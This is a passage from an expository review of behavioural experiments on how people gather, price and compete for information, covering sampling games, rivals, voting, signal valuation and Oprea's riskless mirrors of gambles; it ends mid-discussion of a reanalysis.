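Fiedler and colleagues then changed the game in several ways that should have encouraged people to decide faster. Each change moved behaviour in the right direction, but not far enough:

| Change to the game | Arrows per fund | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on arrows | 8.9 | 45 |
| Limit of 8 or 12 arrows per fund | 6.0 | 53 |
| Arrows appear while the player holds the space bar | 8.2 | 47 |
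| Player presses a key for every pair of arrows | 7.5 | 53 |

In the urn experiment, the computer kept buying balls until the student stopped it, which could have caused the oversampling. The last two rows show that having to ask for each piece of evidence reduced the number only slightly, so automatic drawing is unlikely to be the main reason for oversampling in this game.

In another experiment, one group stopped losing points for wrong choices after ten minutes under the usual rules. Because a wrong choice then lost them only time, players needed just one arrow per choice, which would have earned roughly 150 points in ten minutes. They cut their sample only from 8.9 arrows per fund to 7.0, and earned 68 points. Most of them reported switching to a faster strategy, so they understood that they should sample less, but not how much less.

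When the penalty for a wrong choice rose to three points, a second group of players went from watching 10.2 arrows per fund to 15.5, although Fiedler and colleagues estimated the best number at about 8.5. This result helps to rule out the explanation that people collect too much information only because the best number is close to the minimum, since these players had plenty of room to collect too little.

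One reason may be that people underrate small samples. In the second experiment, players guessed that they had been right 72% of the time overall, when the true figure was 80%. For choices based on fewer than eight arrows per fund, they guessed 58%, about 22 points too low. Choices based on small samples are often right in this game partly because people stop early when the evidence happens to be clear and keep watching when it is mixed.

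Fiedler and colleagues also point out that a player learns immediately whether a choice was right, but can judge whether it was fast enough only by comparing it with another way of playing. Slow choices leave time for fewer choices, and feedback doesn't show the ones missed. If this is the reason for the bias, it should disappear when evidence costs points directly. McCaughey's doctoral thesis, *Information Costs in Sample-Based Decisions* (2023), which brings these experiments together, describes four experiments in which it did cost points. Players bought too many observations only when the best number was one, and too few when information was cheap, much like the students who bought balls from urns. They adjusted to a new price as soon as they heard it, though by too little, and hardly improved afterwards. Feedback after every choice, or a summary after every ten, made no difference.

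People in those experiments therefore showed no general preference for more evidence, which supports the idea that it matters whether they can see what they give up to get it. The card game fits this idea less well, because students could see their budget on a counter and still turned over too many cards. But the counter showed only how many cards remained, not how many points they gave up by turning over another.

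### Learning from a fast opponent

People who never try a faster strategy cannot learn that it works better. Nathaniel Phillips and colleagues showed in 2014 that people sample far less when a rival can choose before them, so the Heidelberg group used a rival to force players to speed up. They had 101 people play two ten-minute blocks of the fund game. In the first block, one group played against a computer that saw the same arrows and usually stopped once the arrows showed a small lead. Whoever stopped first made the choice, and the other got nothing. A second group watched a computer teammate play against the rival, and a third watched the teammate play alone. The control group played the ordinary game. In the second block, everyone played the ordinary game alone.

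The rival made people much faster while it was there. According to McCaughey, these players then took samples only a little smaller than the control group's in the second block, still far above the best size, and still believed that a moderate pace paid better than a fast one. The published article, *Rivals reloaded* (McCaughey, Ziegler and Fiedler, 2024), is more positive about the same experiment, reporting that the extra speed carried over to the second block, although players slowed down again. Watching a fast teammate, with or without a rival, reduced samples by a similar amount.

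Watching worked about as well as competing, so people cannot have learned from the pressure of competition. They may have learned that smaller samples earn more, or they may have stayed close to the pace they had just seen. McCaughey considers the second possibility plausible, because players could have based their opinions about the best pace on how they had played, instead of choosing their pace based on those opinions. The rival's disappearance may also have misled players, who could reasonably think that speed mattered only for beating an opponent.

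McCaughey offers one more defence of people who don't improve. Finding a better strategy takes effort, and some of the strategies a person tries on the way will be worse than the current one. If the possible gain is small, it makes sense to stay with a strategy that works tolerably well. This could apply to the experiments in which players spent points on evidence, where their balances were not much below the best possible, and to the card game, where turning seven cards instead of five lowers expected pay by 43 cents a block. It is a weak defence in the timed game, where a player could have earned far more by watching fewer arrows. The more likely explanation there is that most players did not know how much pay they were giving up for accuracy.

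## Gathering evidence in competition with others

The computer rival in the fund game made players hurry while it was there. They had good reason to, because evidence is worthless once somebody else has made the choice. A sample that would be too small for someone working alone may therefore be the right size in a race. Other people also change the amount of evidence that maximises a person's expected payoff when there is no race. A juror can rely on what the other jurors have noticed, and an analyst whose bonus depends on rank has to think about colleagues' results.

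### When only the first right answer counts

Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery if they publish it first. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, modelled this rule in an experiment with 260 students at Arizona State University. Each player saw a grid of 25 black tiles hiding two colours and had to say which colour was in the majority. The majority had 13, 15 or 17 tiles. Players could turn over one tile per second and guess at any time, winning 15 cents if right and losing 15 cents if wrong. Some played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier solo player, and their own guess did not count if that rival had already guessed correctly.

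Suppose that the player is right with probability p and the rival with probability q. A guess made before the rival's is worth 2p − 1 points on average. A later guess counts only if the rival was wrong, so it is worth:

(1 − q) × (2p − 1)

Guessing just before a rival, on nearly the same evidence, earns more than turning every tile if the rival is right more than two-thirds of the time. Against a rival who is right 80% of the time, guessing first earns almost 0.6 points per grid, while turning every tile and always being right earns only 0.2. Against a hasty rival who is right only 60% of the time, guessing first earns less than 0.2 points and turning every tile earns 0.4. The formula overstates the value of guessing slightly after the rival, because both players saw the same colours in the same order and would often have made the same mistake.

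Students with a rival turned 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than solo players (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were right 7 percentage points less often (3 to 11). These results are fairly firm, because the journal had accepted the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the main experiment began. The design may understate the effect of having a rival, because each extra tile used up a second of a solo player's 20 minutes, whereas players with a rival worked through a fixed set of grids, however long they took.

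A payoff-maximising player would accept the loss of accuracy to avoid coming second, so the loss is not in itself a mistake. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that players with a rival earned less per minute. But they did not show that players reduced the evidence they gathered by the right amount, which depends on the rival's pace. Players could learn about that pace only from messages telling them they had guessed too late.

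In another version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning each tile, so they could beat the rival by calculating faster. But solving times with and without a rival differed by only 0.02 seconds on average, and players with a rival again turned about three fewer tiles. Earlier experiments had often found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing earlier was the easier way to win, though the problems may also have been too easy to leave much room for improvement.

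Some journals now let researchers publish a finding that someone else has just published first. The equivalent in the tile game would be awarding points for a correct second guess. If a correct second guess earned half a point, guessing just ahead of the rival would be better than turning every tile only if the rival was right more than 80% of the time, instead of two-thirds. In 2021 Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan explored such reforms in a computer model where simulated scientists adopted the habits of successful ones. Rewarding scientists for publishing first led them towards smaller samples, and larger rewards for second place weakened the effect. The model shows where such incentives could lead over time, but it is not evidence of how people behave.

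### Choosing before a rival does

Rivals can also compete for the options themselves. In the 2014 game by Phillips and colleagues, two players draw outcomes from the same two gambles for free. The first to stop picks a gamble, and the other player gets the one left. Renato Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience: Competitive search and choice in kind and wicked environments*, reports that competition cut the median number of draws from 18 to one. The players who chose first still got the gamble with the higher expected value 58% of the time.

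Stopping so early can be sensible. A player who chooses first and is right 58% of the time leaves the better gamble to the other player only 42% of the time. If the rival plans to stop after a certain number of draws, a player does better to stop one draw earlier, as long as the evidence so far gives a better-than-even chance of picking the better gamble. The rival can reason the same way, which pushes both towards the minimum number of draws. This does not reduce the pair's combined expected winnings, because one player always gets the better gamble and the other gets the worse one.

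The argument fails if small samples mislead. Frey tested this with 277 online participants. Each made eight choices, either alone or against a new rival each time. In the simplest set of problems, the gambles had no rare outcomes, so two draws were enough to find the better one. In the other two sets, one gamble usually looked slightly better or worse than the other, but rare, extreme outcomes made its true average very different. A participant's score for each choice was the average of 100 outcomes from the chosen gamble, so even cautious people had little reason to avoid the gamble with the higher expected value.

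| Type of problem | Draws alone | Draws with a rival | Chose the better gamble, alone | Chose the better gamble, first to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rare outcomes | 13.7 | 4.3 | 90% | 83% |
| Rare outcomes, moderate version | 14.8 | about 4 | 89% | 74% |
| Rare outcomes, extreme version | 14.3 | about 4 | 74% | 62% |

The players who stopped first got the better gamble more than half the time even in the extreme version, so being first was still an advantage. People did not draw more when rare outcomes made it worthwhile, whether alone or with a rival. This departs from the best policy but is hard to avoid, because people who miss the rare outcomes have no sign that they need more draws. Participants also saw the results of their choices only at the end.

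Frey argues that the small samples were efficient, because many people with a rival stopped near the number of draws that minimised the time spent per unit of expected reward. That benchmark is doubtful, because someone with a fixed number of choices to make should keep drawing as long as the next draw is worth more than the time it takes, which usually means going beyond that number. The expected rewards also came from a simulation of people choosing alone, which leaves out the chance that the rival chooses first.

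Participants may have wanted to choose for the sake of choosing, as well as to earn more. They rated the importance of choosing before the other player at 70 out of 100 on average, and those who had not chosen first in one round were 13 percentage points more likely to choose first in the next. Choosing first also paid better, so either motive could explain both results. When asked whether choosing first or getting the better option mattered more, most leaned towards getting the better option.

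### When pay depends on rank

In a third kind of competition, a person's pay depends on how their results compare with other people's, but nobody can be too late. After the first block of the forecasting game, 205 of the 400 students competed in groups of five. In each later block, the top scorer in a group earned $2.50 a point, the lowest scorer earned $0.50, and the other three earned the usual $1.50.

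Turning few cards makes a score more variable, which raises the chance of coming first and also of coming last. Coming first adds more to a player's pay than coming last takes away, because the higher rate applies to a high score. A winner with 12 points earns $12 more than at the ordinary rate, while a loser with two points earns $2 less. Brookins and colleagues simulated the game and found that a risk-neutral player should turn five cards per forecast if the other four players all turn the same number, anywhere from five to fifteen. The benchmark is therefore 20 forecasts per block, the same as under ordinary pay. A very cautious player should still turn all fifteen cards.

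Before each new block, some students saw how many cards the others in their group had turned on average, some saw the others' scores, some saw both and some saw neither. These four conditions, combined with the two kinds of pay, made eight treatments of 35 to 80 students each. The table shows the average number of forecasts. Students who made more forecasts gathered less evidence for each.

| News about the group | Block 2, ordinary pay | Block 2, competing | Block 4, ordinary pay | Block 4, competing |
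|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Cards turned | 11.9 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Scores | 11.5 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Both | 12.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

Brookins and colleagues compared students in the second block, controlling for each student's number of forecasts and luck in the first. Among students without news, those who competed made 1.15 fewer forecasts than those on ordinary pay, so they gathered slightly more evidence (p = 0.092). Among students with news of any kind, those who competed made 0.98 more forecasts, so they gathered less (p = 0.011).

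The first result is weak, because a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if competition made no difference. The gap was also in the opposite direction from what Brookins and colleagues had expected, and it disappeared in the last two blocks. The second result is stronger. The estimated difference was almost the same in the last two blocks (0.97 forecasts), but it was no longer statistically significant. Those blocks are also harder to interpret, because by then students were reacting to peers who had already reacted to the treatment. Across all the treatments, competition had no reliable effect.

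At the numbers of cards students were turning, making one more or one fewer forecast changes the expected score by only about 0.2 points. That is worth 30 cents at the ordinary rate if the computer picks that block for payment. But students were much further than one forecast from the best strategy, averaging 13.5 forecasts even in the boldest treatment, over six short of 20.

Brookins and colleagues suggest that competitors without news doubted their own ability and feared coming last, and that news reassured them. They did not measure confidence, so this is a guess. Students rarely copied one another, and almost none of those who could see how many cards the others turned reported doing so.

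Students who saw both cards and scores could have learned that turning fewer cards leads to higher scores, but with only five scores to go on, the evidence was often misleading. Across the 31 groups that saw both, the correlation between making more forecasts and scoring higher ranged from −0.89 to 0.82. Students on ordinary pay made more forecasts when their group's results favoured it, which was reasonable given the evidence they had. Students who competed did not respond to their group's results in this way. Among those who saw only scores, there are signs that competitors took more risk the further they had been behind the leader, even though the ranking started afresh in every block and they had no deficit to make up.

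### When others can gather the evidence

When one member of a group that decides by vote buys evidence, everyone benefits, so each member is tempted to leave the buying to others. In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) had 368 students in Pittsburgh vote in groups of 3, 7 or 13 on whether a jar was mostly red or mostly blue. Before voting, each student could pay to draw a ball privately. In most sessions the ball matched the jar's colour 70% of the time, and in others it always did. If the majority voted for the right colour, every member won 100 points, worth $1. Each session had 25 rounds, and the computer formed new groups each round.

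A student's ball can affect the result only if the other members' votes are tied. With a 70% ball, the expected gain to the buyer is therefore:

100 × (0.7 − 0.5) × chance of a tie = 20 points × chance of a tie

Someone deciding alone should pay up to 20 points for a ball. In a group of three where the other two both buy balls, the chance of a tie is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so a ball is worth 8.4 points. In a group of 13 where nobody else buys, the others vote at random and tie 23% of the time, so a ball is worth about 4.5 points. At a price of 8 points, everybody should therefore buy in groups of three and nobody should buy in groups of 13. These predictions are equilibria, meaning that no member could earn more by changing only their own choice.

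The last column of the table shows the calculated value of a ball to a buyer, given how often the other students actually bought.

| Accuracy of the ball | Group size | Price | Equilibrium share buying | Actual share buying | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 9.2 |
| 70% | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 9.5 |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 9.9 |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 4.6 |
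| 70% | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 5.5 |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 8.4 |
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 5.2 |

Groups of 7 and 13 bought more of the unreliable balls than the equilibrium predicts. Groups of three bought more than predicted at the highest price and fewer at the two lower prices. With perfectly reliable balls, students came close to the prediction, perhaps because it is easier to see that a second ball is less useful when a colleague is already informed.

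Buying too much helped the groups. Groups of 13 chose the right colour 76% of the time, compared with the 50% that equilibrium predicts. After paying for the balls, members earned about 72 points a round on average instead of 50. Each buyer still lost about 4 points by buying, but the other 12 members gained. Students who cared about the group's earnings could have had a good reason to buy, but this does not explain why many students did not buy in the groups of three when a ball cost 5 or 8 points, since buying then paid even for a selfish person.

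Bhattacharya and colleagues considered whether students decided as if they were the only voter. That would explain why so many bought at 5 or 8 points in large groups, but it cannot explain why some students in groups of three did not buy. They then fitted a model of random error, similar to the Fechner model. Errors can only raise a predicted share of 0% and lower one of 100%, so the model produces both too much buying and too little. Adding risk aversion improved the fit modestly, but the estimate of risk aversion came from the same choices it was meant to explain.

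In the model, everyone is also equally prone to error, but individual students were much more consistent than that implies. In groups of 13, 28% bought a ball in all 25 rounds and 30% never bought one. If every student had bought at random 46% of the time, almost certainly none would have bought in all 25 rounds. The students seem to have followed different rules, and those who always bought may have decided as if they were alone. That would not explain the one student in eight who bought in every round at a price of 25 points, which is more than a ball is worth to someone deciding alone.

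## Putting a price on information

Many of the voters misjudged what a ball was worth, but their choices don't show why. To find out, experimenters sell a single signal or a small package of signals, so buyers don't have to plan when to stop. They compare what people will pay with what the information is worth to a risk-neutral person who interprets it correctly. People often pay for worthless evidence and sometimes offer too little for valuable evidence. They may misjudge how much the evidence will help, or want it for reasons other than money.

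### From a wrong belief to a wrong price

The earlier urn calculations used Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds after the signal = odds before it × (chance of the signal if the state is true / chance of the signal if it is false)

In *Pre-Decisional Information Acquisition*, a working paper from the University of Trier, Rieger, Wang and Hausmann gave 93 students in Zurich a task in which this rule yields an exact value. A manager has to open a branch in one of two cities, one of which would earn 100,000 units of play money and the other nothing. The manager gets one consultant's recommendation for free and can buy two more as a package.

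If each recommendation is right 70% of the time, the free one moves the odds from even to 7 to 3 in favour of the city it names. One contrary recommendation brings the odds back to even, and a second makes them 3 to 7. The package therefore changes the manager's choice only if both new recommendations contradict the free one, which happens 21% of the time. Switching cities then raises the chance of being right from 30% to 70%. The package therefore raises the manager's overall chance of being right by 0.21 × 0.4 = 8.4 percentage points, from 70% to 78.4%, which makes the package worth 8,400 units.

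A manager who expects to be right 90% of the time with the package will value it at 20,000 units and will pay 10,000 for it. In this task, each percentage point by which people overestimate their accuracy with the package adds 1,000 units to the most they will pay.

### Five explanations for buying too much

The students made 45 of these decisions, with different prices and reliabilities, and bought the package 26.2% of the time. In 19.5% of all cases they bought a package that cost more than it was worth, and in 12.3% they turned down one worth buying. The difference of 7.2 points is their net overbuying. These figures imply that students bought about 35% of the packages that were worth the price and 24% of those that were not, so a package's value had little influence on whether they bought it.

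To test whether risk aversion explained why students bought information packages, Rieger and colleagues presented the same decisions as gambles. For example, a student could take a 70% chance of 100,000 units or pay 10,000 for a 78.4% chance. A student who bought a package out of caution should also pay for the better odds, but students bought packages 10.9 percentage points more often than they chose the matching gambles.

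The students also estimated how often they would be right with the package. When the gambles used these estimates instead of the true probabilities, students chose the gambles 2.4 points more often than they had bought the packages, so the overbuying disappeared. This also counts against overoptimism, since people who expected to be lucky would have bought more often than their own estimates justified.

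The remaining explanations were ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) and curiosity. Stating only a range for the reliability of the new recommendations did not significantly change net overbuying (9% against 7%). To test curiosity, Rieger and colleagues let students decide without the package and then pay a small fee to see what it contained. The students paid in only 3.2% of cases.

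Rieger and colleagues concluded that misjudged probabilities explain nearly all the overbuying. The evidence against risk aversion as the cause is good, but the evidence for misjudgement is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The average overestimate was only 1.8 percentage points, worth 1,800 units, while packages cost between 2,000 and 80,000. Misjudgement and ambiguity together explained 1% of the variation in overbuying.

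The software also rejected any estimate below the reliability of the free recommendation. If that reliability is 80% and the other recommendations are 60% reliable, even two contrary recommendations leave the odds at 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.8 to 1 in favour of the first city, so the package is worthless. The correct answer, 80%, is then the lowest the software would accept, so participants could err only by overestimating. Careless answers also cost participants little. The 100,000-unit prize was worth about 19 Swiss centimes, and paying 10,000 units for a package worth 8,400 lost them 0.3 centimes on average.

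### Prices that respond too little to quality

People can also misjudge a signal by reacting too little to it. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that the amount people will pay for a signal rises too slowly as it becomes more informative, so they undervalue good information.

In the first urn example, where a correct guess pays $20, a ball that is right 60% of the time is worth $2, and a signal that is right 90% of the time would be worth $8. Someone who updates only to the square root of the correct odds would reach 3 to 1 after the better signal instead of 9 to 1, so they would expect to be right 75% of the time and pay at most $5 for it. They would pay at most about $1 for the weaker signal.

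Ambuehl and Li also found that people have a disproportionate preference for signals that may bring certainty. For example, a signal might always read "red" when the state is red, and read "blue" half the time when the state is blue. A "blue" reading proves the state is blue, while a "red" reading makes red two-thirds likely. Following the signal gives the right answer 75% of the time, so it is worth $5, the same as a signal that is right 75% of the time in both states but never gives certainty. People with this bias would pay more for the first signal. Ambuehl and Li attribute both biases mainly to how people update their beliefs.

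People can offer far too much for information while responding only weakly to its quality. In *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Çelen, Geng and Li, 2020), 100 students in Xiamen saw one ball from one of two urns. They guessed the urn, then named the most they would pay to see one or three more balls before guessing again. A correct final guess won 300 tokens, worth 30 yuan. The computer picked a random price between 0 and 300 tokens, and students who had named at least that much bought the balls at that price. Naming the true value is the best strategy, because the amount students name affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

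The table shows the average prices, in tokens, in the three sessions where students did not learn which urn was right. As in the earlier urn task, a single extra ball is worth nothing by itself.

| Share of the main colour in the urn | Value of three extra balls | Price for three | Price for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 94 | 49 |
| 75% | 28 | 97 | 51 |
| 90% | 22 | 98 | 66 |

Risk aversion cannot explain why students paid for a single ball. If the ball cannot improve the guess, it has no value to anyone who wants only the money, however cautious they are. Some students even named a price of 300 tokens, the whole prize.

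Çelen and colleagues suggest that people who know they sometimes misread evidence have a reason to want more of it. This explains prices of up to 150 tokens. To explain higher prices, they assumed that students also enjoyed feeling confident of winning. Their estimates imply that the average student valued this feeling at over twice the prize, which is hard to believe.

As Çelen and colleagues acknowledge, the pricing method may explain part of the result, because people in earlier experiments misunderstood it and bid too much. Mistakes also cost participants little. Someone who named 49 tokens for a worthless ball would lose about 4 tokens (0.4 yuan) on average, and only one of the 60 rounds counted for payment.

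### Paying to feel sure

Some people pay for information that they can see will not change their decision. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, had students in New York guess which of two boxes held $20. In one version, box A held the money either for certain or with a 60% chance, depending on which of two equally likely states the computer had picked. Box A was therefore the better choice in both states, and held the money 80% of the time. Before choosing, students could pay 50 cents to learn the state. Anyone who cares only about money should refuse, but 18 of 23 students paid.

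The students who paid may have failed to think ahead. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, most students gave up a discount on a holiday so that they could wait for an exam result, although most would have gone whether they passed or failed. Eliaz and Schotter therefore asked a second group to say which box they would choose in each state before offering them the information. Of these 21 students, 11 still paid. Another 21 students chose a box first and could then pay to learn the state before receiving their winnings, but only one of them paid.

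Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they decide, since people who were merely curious would also have paid for the information after choosing. In their model, a person with a chance θ of winning gets a satisfaction of θ + v(θ), where v is a convex function, so extra confidence matters more the closer the person is to certainty. Suppose v(θ) = θ². Choosing without the information gives an 80% chance of winning and a satisfaction of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Learning the state changes that chance to 100% half the time, for a satisfaction of 1 + 1 = 2, and to 60% the other half, for a satisfaction of 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96. Average satisfaction therefore rises to 1.48, although the overall chance of winning is still 80%.

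The groups were small, so the fall from 18 of 23 to 11 of 21 could be due to chance. The fall to one of 21 is too large for that, but students may have paid because they wrongly believed that the information might help them choose, which would also lead them to pay before choosing and not afterwards. Asking students to think first should have corrected that belief, so the evidence that they paid to feel confident in their choice comes largely from the 11 who paid anyway.

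The results also affect how to interpret the Zurich experiment. Its curiosity option supplied the recommendations only after the decision, when people who wanted to feel confident in their choice no longer had a reason to pay. The low uptake of 3.2% therefore does not rule out that motive. However, if students had bought packages to feel confident, they should have bought them more often than they chose gambles based on their own estimates, and they did not.

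### When information is hard to use

People can also avoid useless information. Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, reports experiments that used easy-to-read signals to separate the demand for information from mistakes in interpreting it. In one of them, "Too Much Information" (joint work with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel), people strongly wanted informative signals that could improve their choices but avoided those that could not, and sometimes made costly errors as a result. The evidence suggests that taking in information requires effort, and that more informative signals require more.

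This seems to contradict Eliaz and Schotter, in whose experiment students paid for useless information. But those students only had to learn one simple fact, the state of the boxes, which took almost no effort. Feelings about the subject may matter too. According to *The demand for and avoidance of information*, people seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid information about questions they don't.

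Complexity can also lead people to choose less valuable information when all of it is useful. In another of Guan's experiments, the computer picked one of 20 triangles and circles, and participants guessed its shape. Each source of information divided the 20 figures into groups and revealed which group contained the chosen one. With a single source, participants made the best possible guess 98% of the time. But when they chose between two pairs of sources, they picked the more valuable pair only 56% of the time, barely above chance. When Guan merged each pair into one equivalent source, they picked the more valuable one 77% of the time.

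The two pairs always shared one source. Participants tended to ignore it and compare only the other two, so they overlooked how well the sources in each pair worked together. Someone who judges a second newspaper on its own merits may similarly choose one that repeats the first. Participants who received a pair made the best guess 85% of the time. They could use the information fairly well once they had it, but were poor at judging its value in advance. Zurich students had a similar difficulty, since pricing a package meant imagining every combination of recommendations and what they would do after each.

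### Do people trust a signal more if they paid for it?

The price of a signal does not change what the signal means, so it should not affect how people interpret it. Robalo and Sayag (2013), in *Paying is Believing*, tested this with 166 students in Amsterdam. A hidden state had a 40% chance of being "left" and a 60% chance of being "right". The students could see a ball from an urn in which one ball in five was black if the state was left, and three in five if it was right. By Bayes' rule, a black ball lowers the chance of left to 18% and a white ball raises it to 57%.

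Students then chose a number, and the payoff was highest at 20 if the state was left and at 80 if it was right. One group saw the ball for free, and another could pay 0.3 tokens, about 22 euro cents, to see it. People who trust information are more likely to buy it, so a third group had to pay whether they wanted to see the ball or not. The table compares the groups' average choices with the best ones for a risk-neutral person.

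| Ball seen | Best choice | Free | Bought | Forced to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| White | 44 | 41.8 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| None | 58.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 56.0 |

Both groups that paid moved further in the direction of the ball than the group that saw it for free. The two paying groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the effect doesn't come from differences between people who choose to buy and those who don't. Robalo and Sayag estimated that students gave the evidence a weight of about 1.2 when the ball was free and about 1.7 to 1.8 when it cost money. The correct weight is 1, and the estimate for the free ball is not reliably different from that.

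Paying moved students closer to the best choice after a black ball and further from it after a white one. In the published version, *Paying is believing* (2018), Robalo and Sayag likewise report that paying can bring beliefs closer to Bayes' rule. They suggest that paying strengthens a common tendency to expect the state that the evidence most resembles.

If buyers trust their evidence too much, they may stop buying too soon. This could help explain why the students who bought balls from urns stopped early at 10 cents. It does not explain why they bought too many at $1, where the effect of paying should have been at least as strong.

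### Which conditions produce which error

An experiment on choosing schools shows that people who overpay for worthless information can also underpay for useful information. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026), 180 participants in Melbourne competed for a place at school A, which paid 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone and paid each student $40 or $10 with equal probability. Without knowing what B pays, a risk-neutral person prefers A, because B is worth $25 on average. Someone with a place at A who first learns what B pays can choose the better school and expect $35. The information is therefore worth $5 to someone sure of a place at A, $2.50 to someone with a 50% chance, and nothing to someone who has to go to B.

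Participants marked the highest price they would pay on a price list that ran from $0.20 to $6. On average they offered less than the information was worth in all three versions of the experiment, although in one version the shortfall was only marginally significant. Their offers also rose too little when their chance of a place at A improved. Risk aversion lowers the price here, because half the time the information only confirms that A is better. But someone with the square-root utility function would still pay about $4.79 for information worth $5. Artemov and Pan also found that participants underpaid after allowing for their attitudes to risk.

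About 17% of participants offered money for the information when they had no chance of a place at A. Artemov and Pan use this offer as a measure of curiosity. Each extra dollar offered was associated with an offer about 44 cents higher in the main task, and curious participants' offers were further from the correct value. Although curiosity raised offers, participants still underpaid on average.

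People tend to overpay for information when it is worth little and underpay when it is worth a lot. One reason is that they respond too weakly to its value, as Ambuehl and Li found. Another is random error, which raises the average when the correct answer is close to the lowest possible one, as with the $1 balls. In Xiamen the correct prices were between 0 and 28 tokens on a scale that went up to 300. In Melbourne the information was worth up to $5 on a list that ended at $6, which left much more room for offers that were too low. So overpaying on average is weak evidence of a general craving for information.

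Experience seems to reduce overpaying. The Melbourne participants bought too much information at the start of 15 practice rounds, then less as they went on, and in some later rounds too little. In two further sessions in Xiamen, students learned after every round which urn was correct. The average price they offered for three extra balls fell with the quality of the first ball, from 83 tokens at 60% to 66 at 75% and 35 at 90%. The price at 90% was not far above the correct 22, whereas students without feedback had offered 98. Eliaz and Schotter, by contrast, found that students who faced the same boxes repeatedly kept paying to learn the state. Feedback can correct people's misjudgement of the odds, but it gives them no reason to stop paying to feel confident.

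## Valuing gambles with the risk removed

Someone who pays too much for a long shot may enjoy the risk or may have misjudged what the gamble is worth, and the price alone isn't enough to determine which. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea tried to separate these explanations by asking people to value both gambles and sure payments described in the same form. A taste for risk can't change what a sure payment is worth, so anyone who misvalues one has made a mistake. Participants misvalued both in much the same way. Oprea concluded that many departures from expected value are mistakes, but critics replied that his participants were confused.

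### One set of boxes, two ways to pay

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described every gamble as a set of 100 boxes. A 90% chance of $25, for example, became 90 boxes with $25 inside and ten with nothing. In one version, participants received the contents of one box picked at random. In the other, which Oprea called a deterministic mirror of the gamble, they received the average of all 100 boxes, so the same set paid $22.50 for certain. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value this mirror at exactly $22.50, so taking a sure $21 instead is a dominated choice.

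Each participant valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors, mostly with price lists in which the sure sum rose in $1 steps. Ten of the sets had a gain or a loss of $25 in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 boxes. The other two, which measured loss aversion, had a loss of $10 or $15 in half of the boxes, and the list showed how large a gain the other half had to hold before the participant preferred the set to $0. The mirrors of these two sets need not involve any loss. With a loss of $10 and a gain of $14, the mirror pays (14 − 10) / 2 = $2, so a person who chooses $0 gives up $2.

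Participants met all the gambles first or all the mirrors first, at random, and did not know that the other kind would follow. The 673 participants took part in five versions:

| Version | Participants | Difference from the main version |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 184 | None (online, with price lists) |
| Named prices | 100 | Participants stated a price, as in the Xiamen experiment |
| Easier sums | 90 | Four boxes instead of 100, and some prizes of $20 |
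| Students | 113 | More practice questions and five times the incentive |
| Earlier run | 186 | A typing error in one example in the instructions |

### The fourfold pattern without risk

In the main version, both the gambles and the mirrors produced the fourfold pattern. Participants overvalued ten $25 boxes and undervalued 90 of them, whether the payment was risky or certain, and these errors reversed for losses. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's valuations of a gamble and its mirror was zero.

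People who departed far from expected value when valuing gambles usually did so with mirrors too. The correlation was 0.68 for the size of the errors, and 0.62 when errors against the expected pattern counted as negative. If the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, people would show it with gambles but not with mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Another 59% showed it at least as strongly with mirrors as with gambles.

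The order of the tasks made little difference. Making the sums easier also made little difference, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. Asking people to state a price instead of filling in a list changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Among the students, who had more practice and more money at stake, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both kinds of task. In their mirrors, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong as in their gambles, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

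Oprea suggests that people find it tiring to work out what a set of boxes is worth to them, so they make a rough guess. Participants who decided quickly, answered repeated questions inconsistently or did badly on a short reasoning test showed the pattern more strongly, for both mirrors and gambles. This explanation is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's students showing the pattern even though the screen displayed each gamble's expected value, because people who know a gamble's average payoff still have to work out how much they dislike the risk.

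A rough guess also costs very little. Someone who values the ten-box mirror at $6.50 instead of $2.50 chooses wrongly in the rows offering $3, $4, $5 and $6, and would lose a total of $8 if every row were paid. With about 26 rows in a list, 28 lists (four were repeats) and a 20% chance of any bonus, the mistake costs about a fifth of a cent on average. For the students it cost about a cent.

### Who understood the boxes?

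Wu's *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (February 2025) announced a reanalysis of Oprea's data by Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four practice questions about a gamble and four about a mirror, both with $16 in half of the boxes and nothing in the rest. One question asked whether the chance of receiving $16 was 0%, 50% or 100%. The answer is 50% for the gamble but 0% for the mirror, which always pays $8. Of all participants, 75% made at least one error, and those who answered wrongly had to try again.

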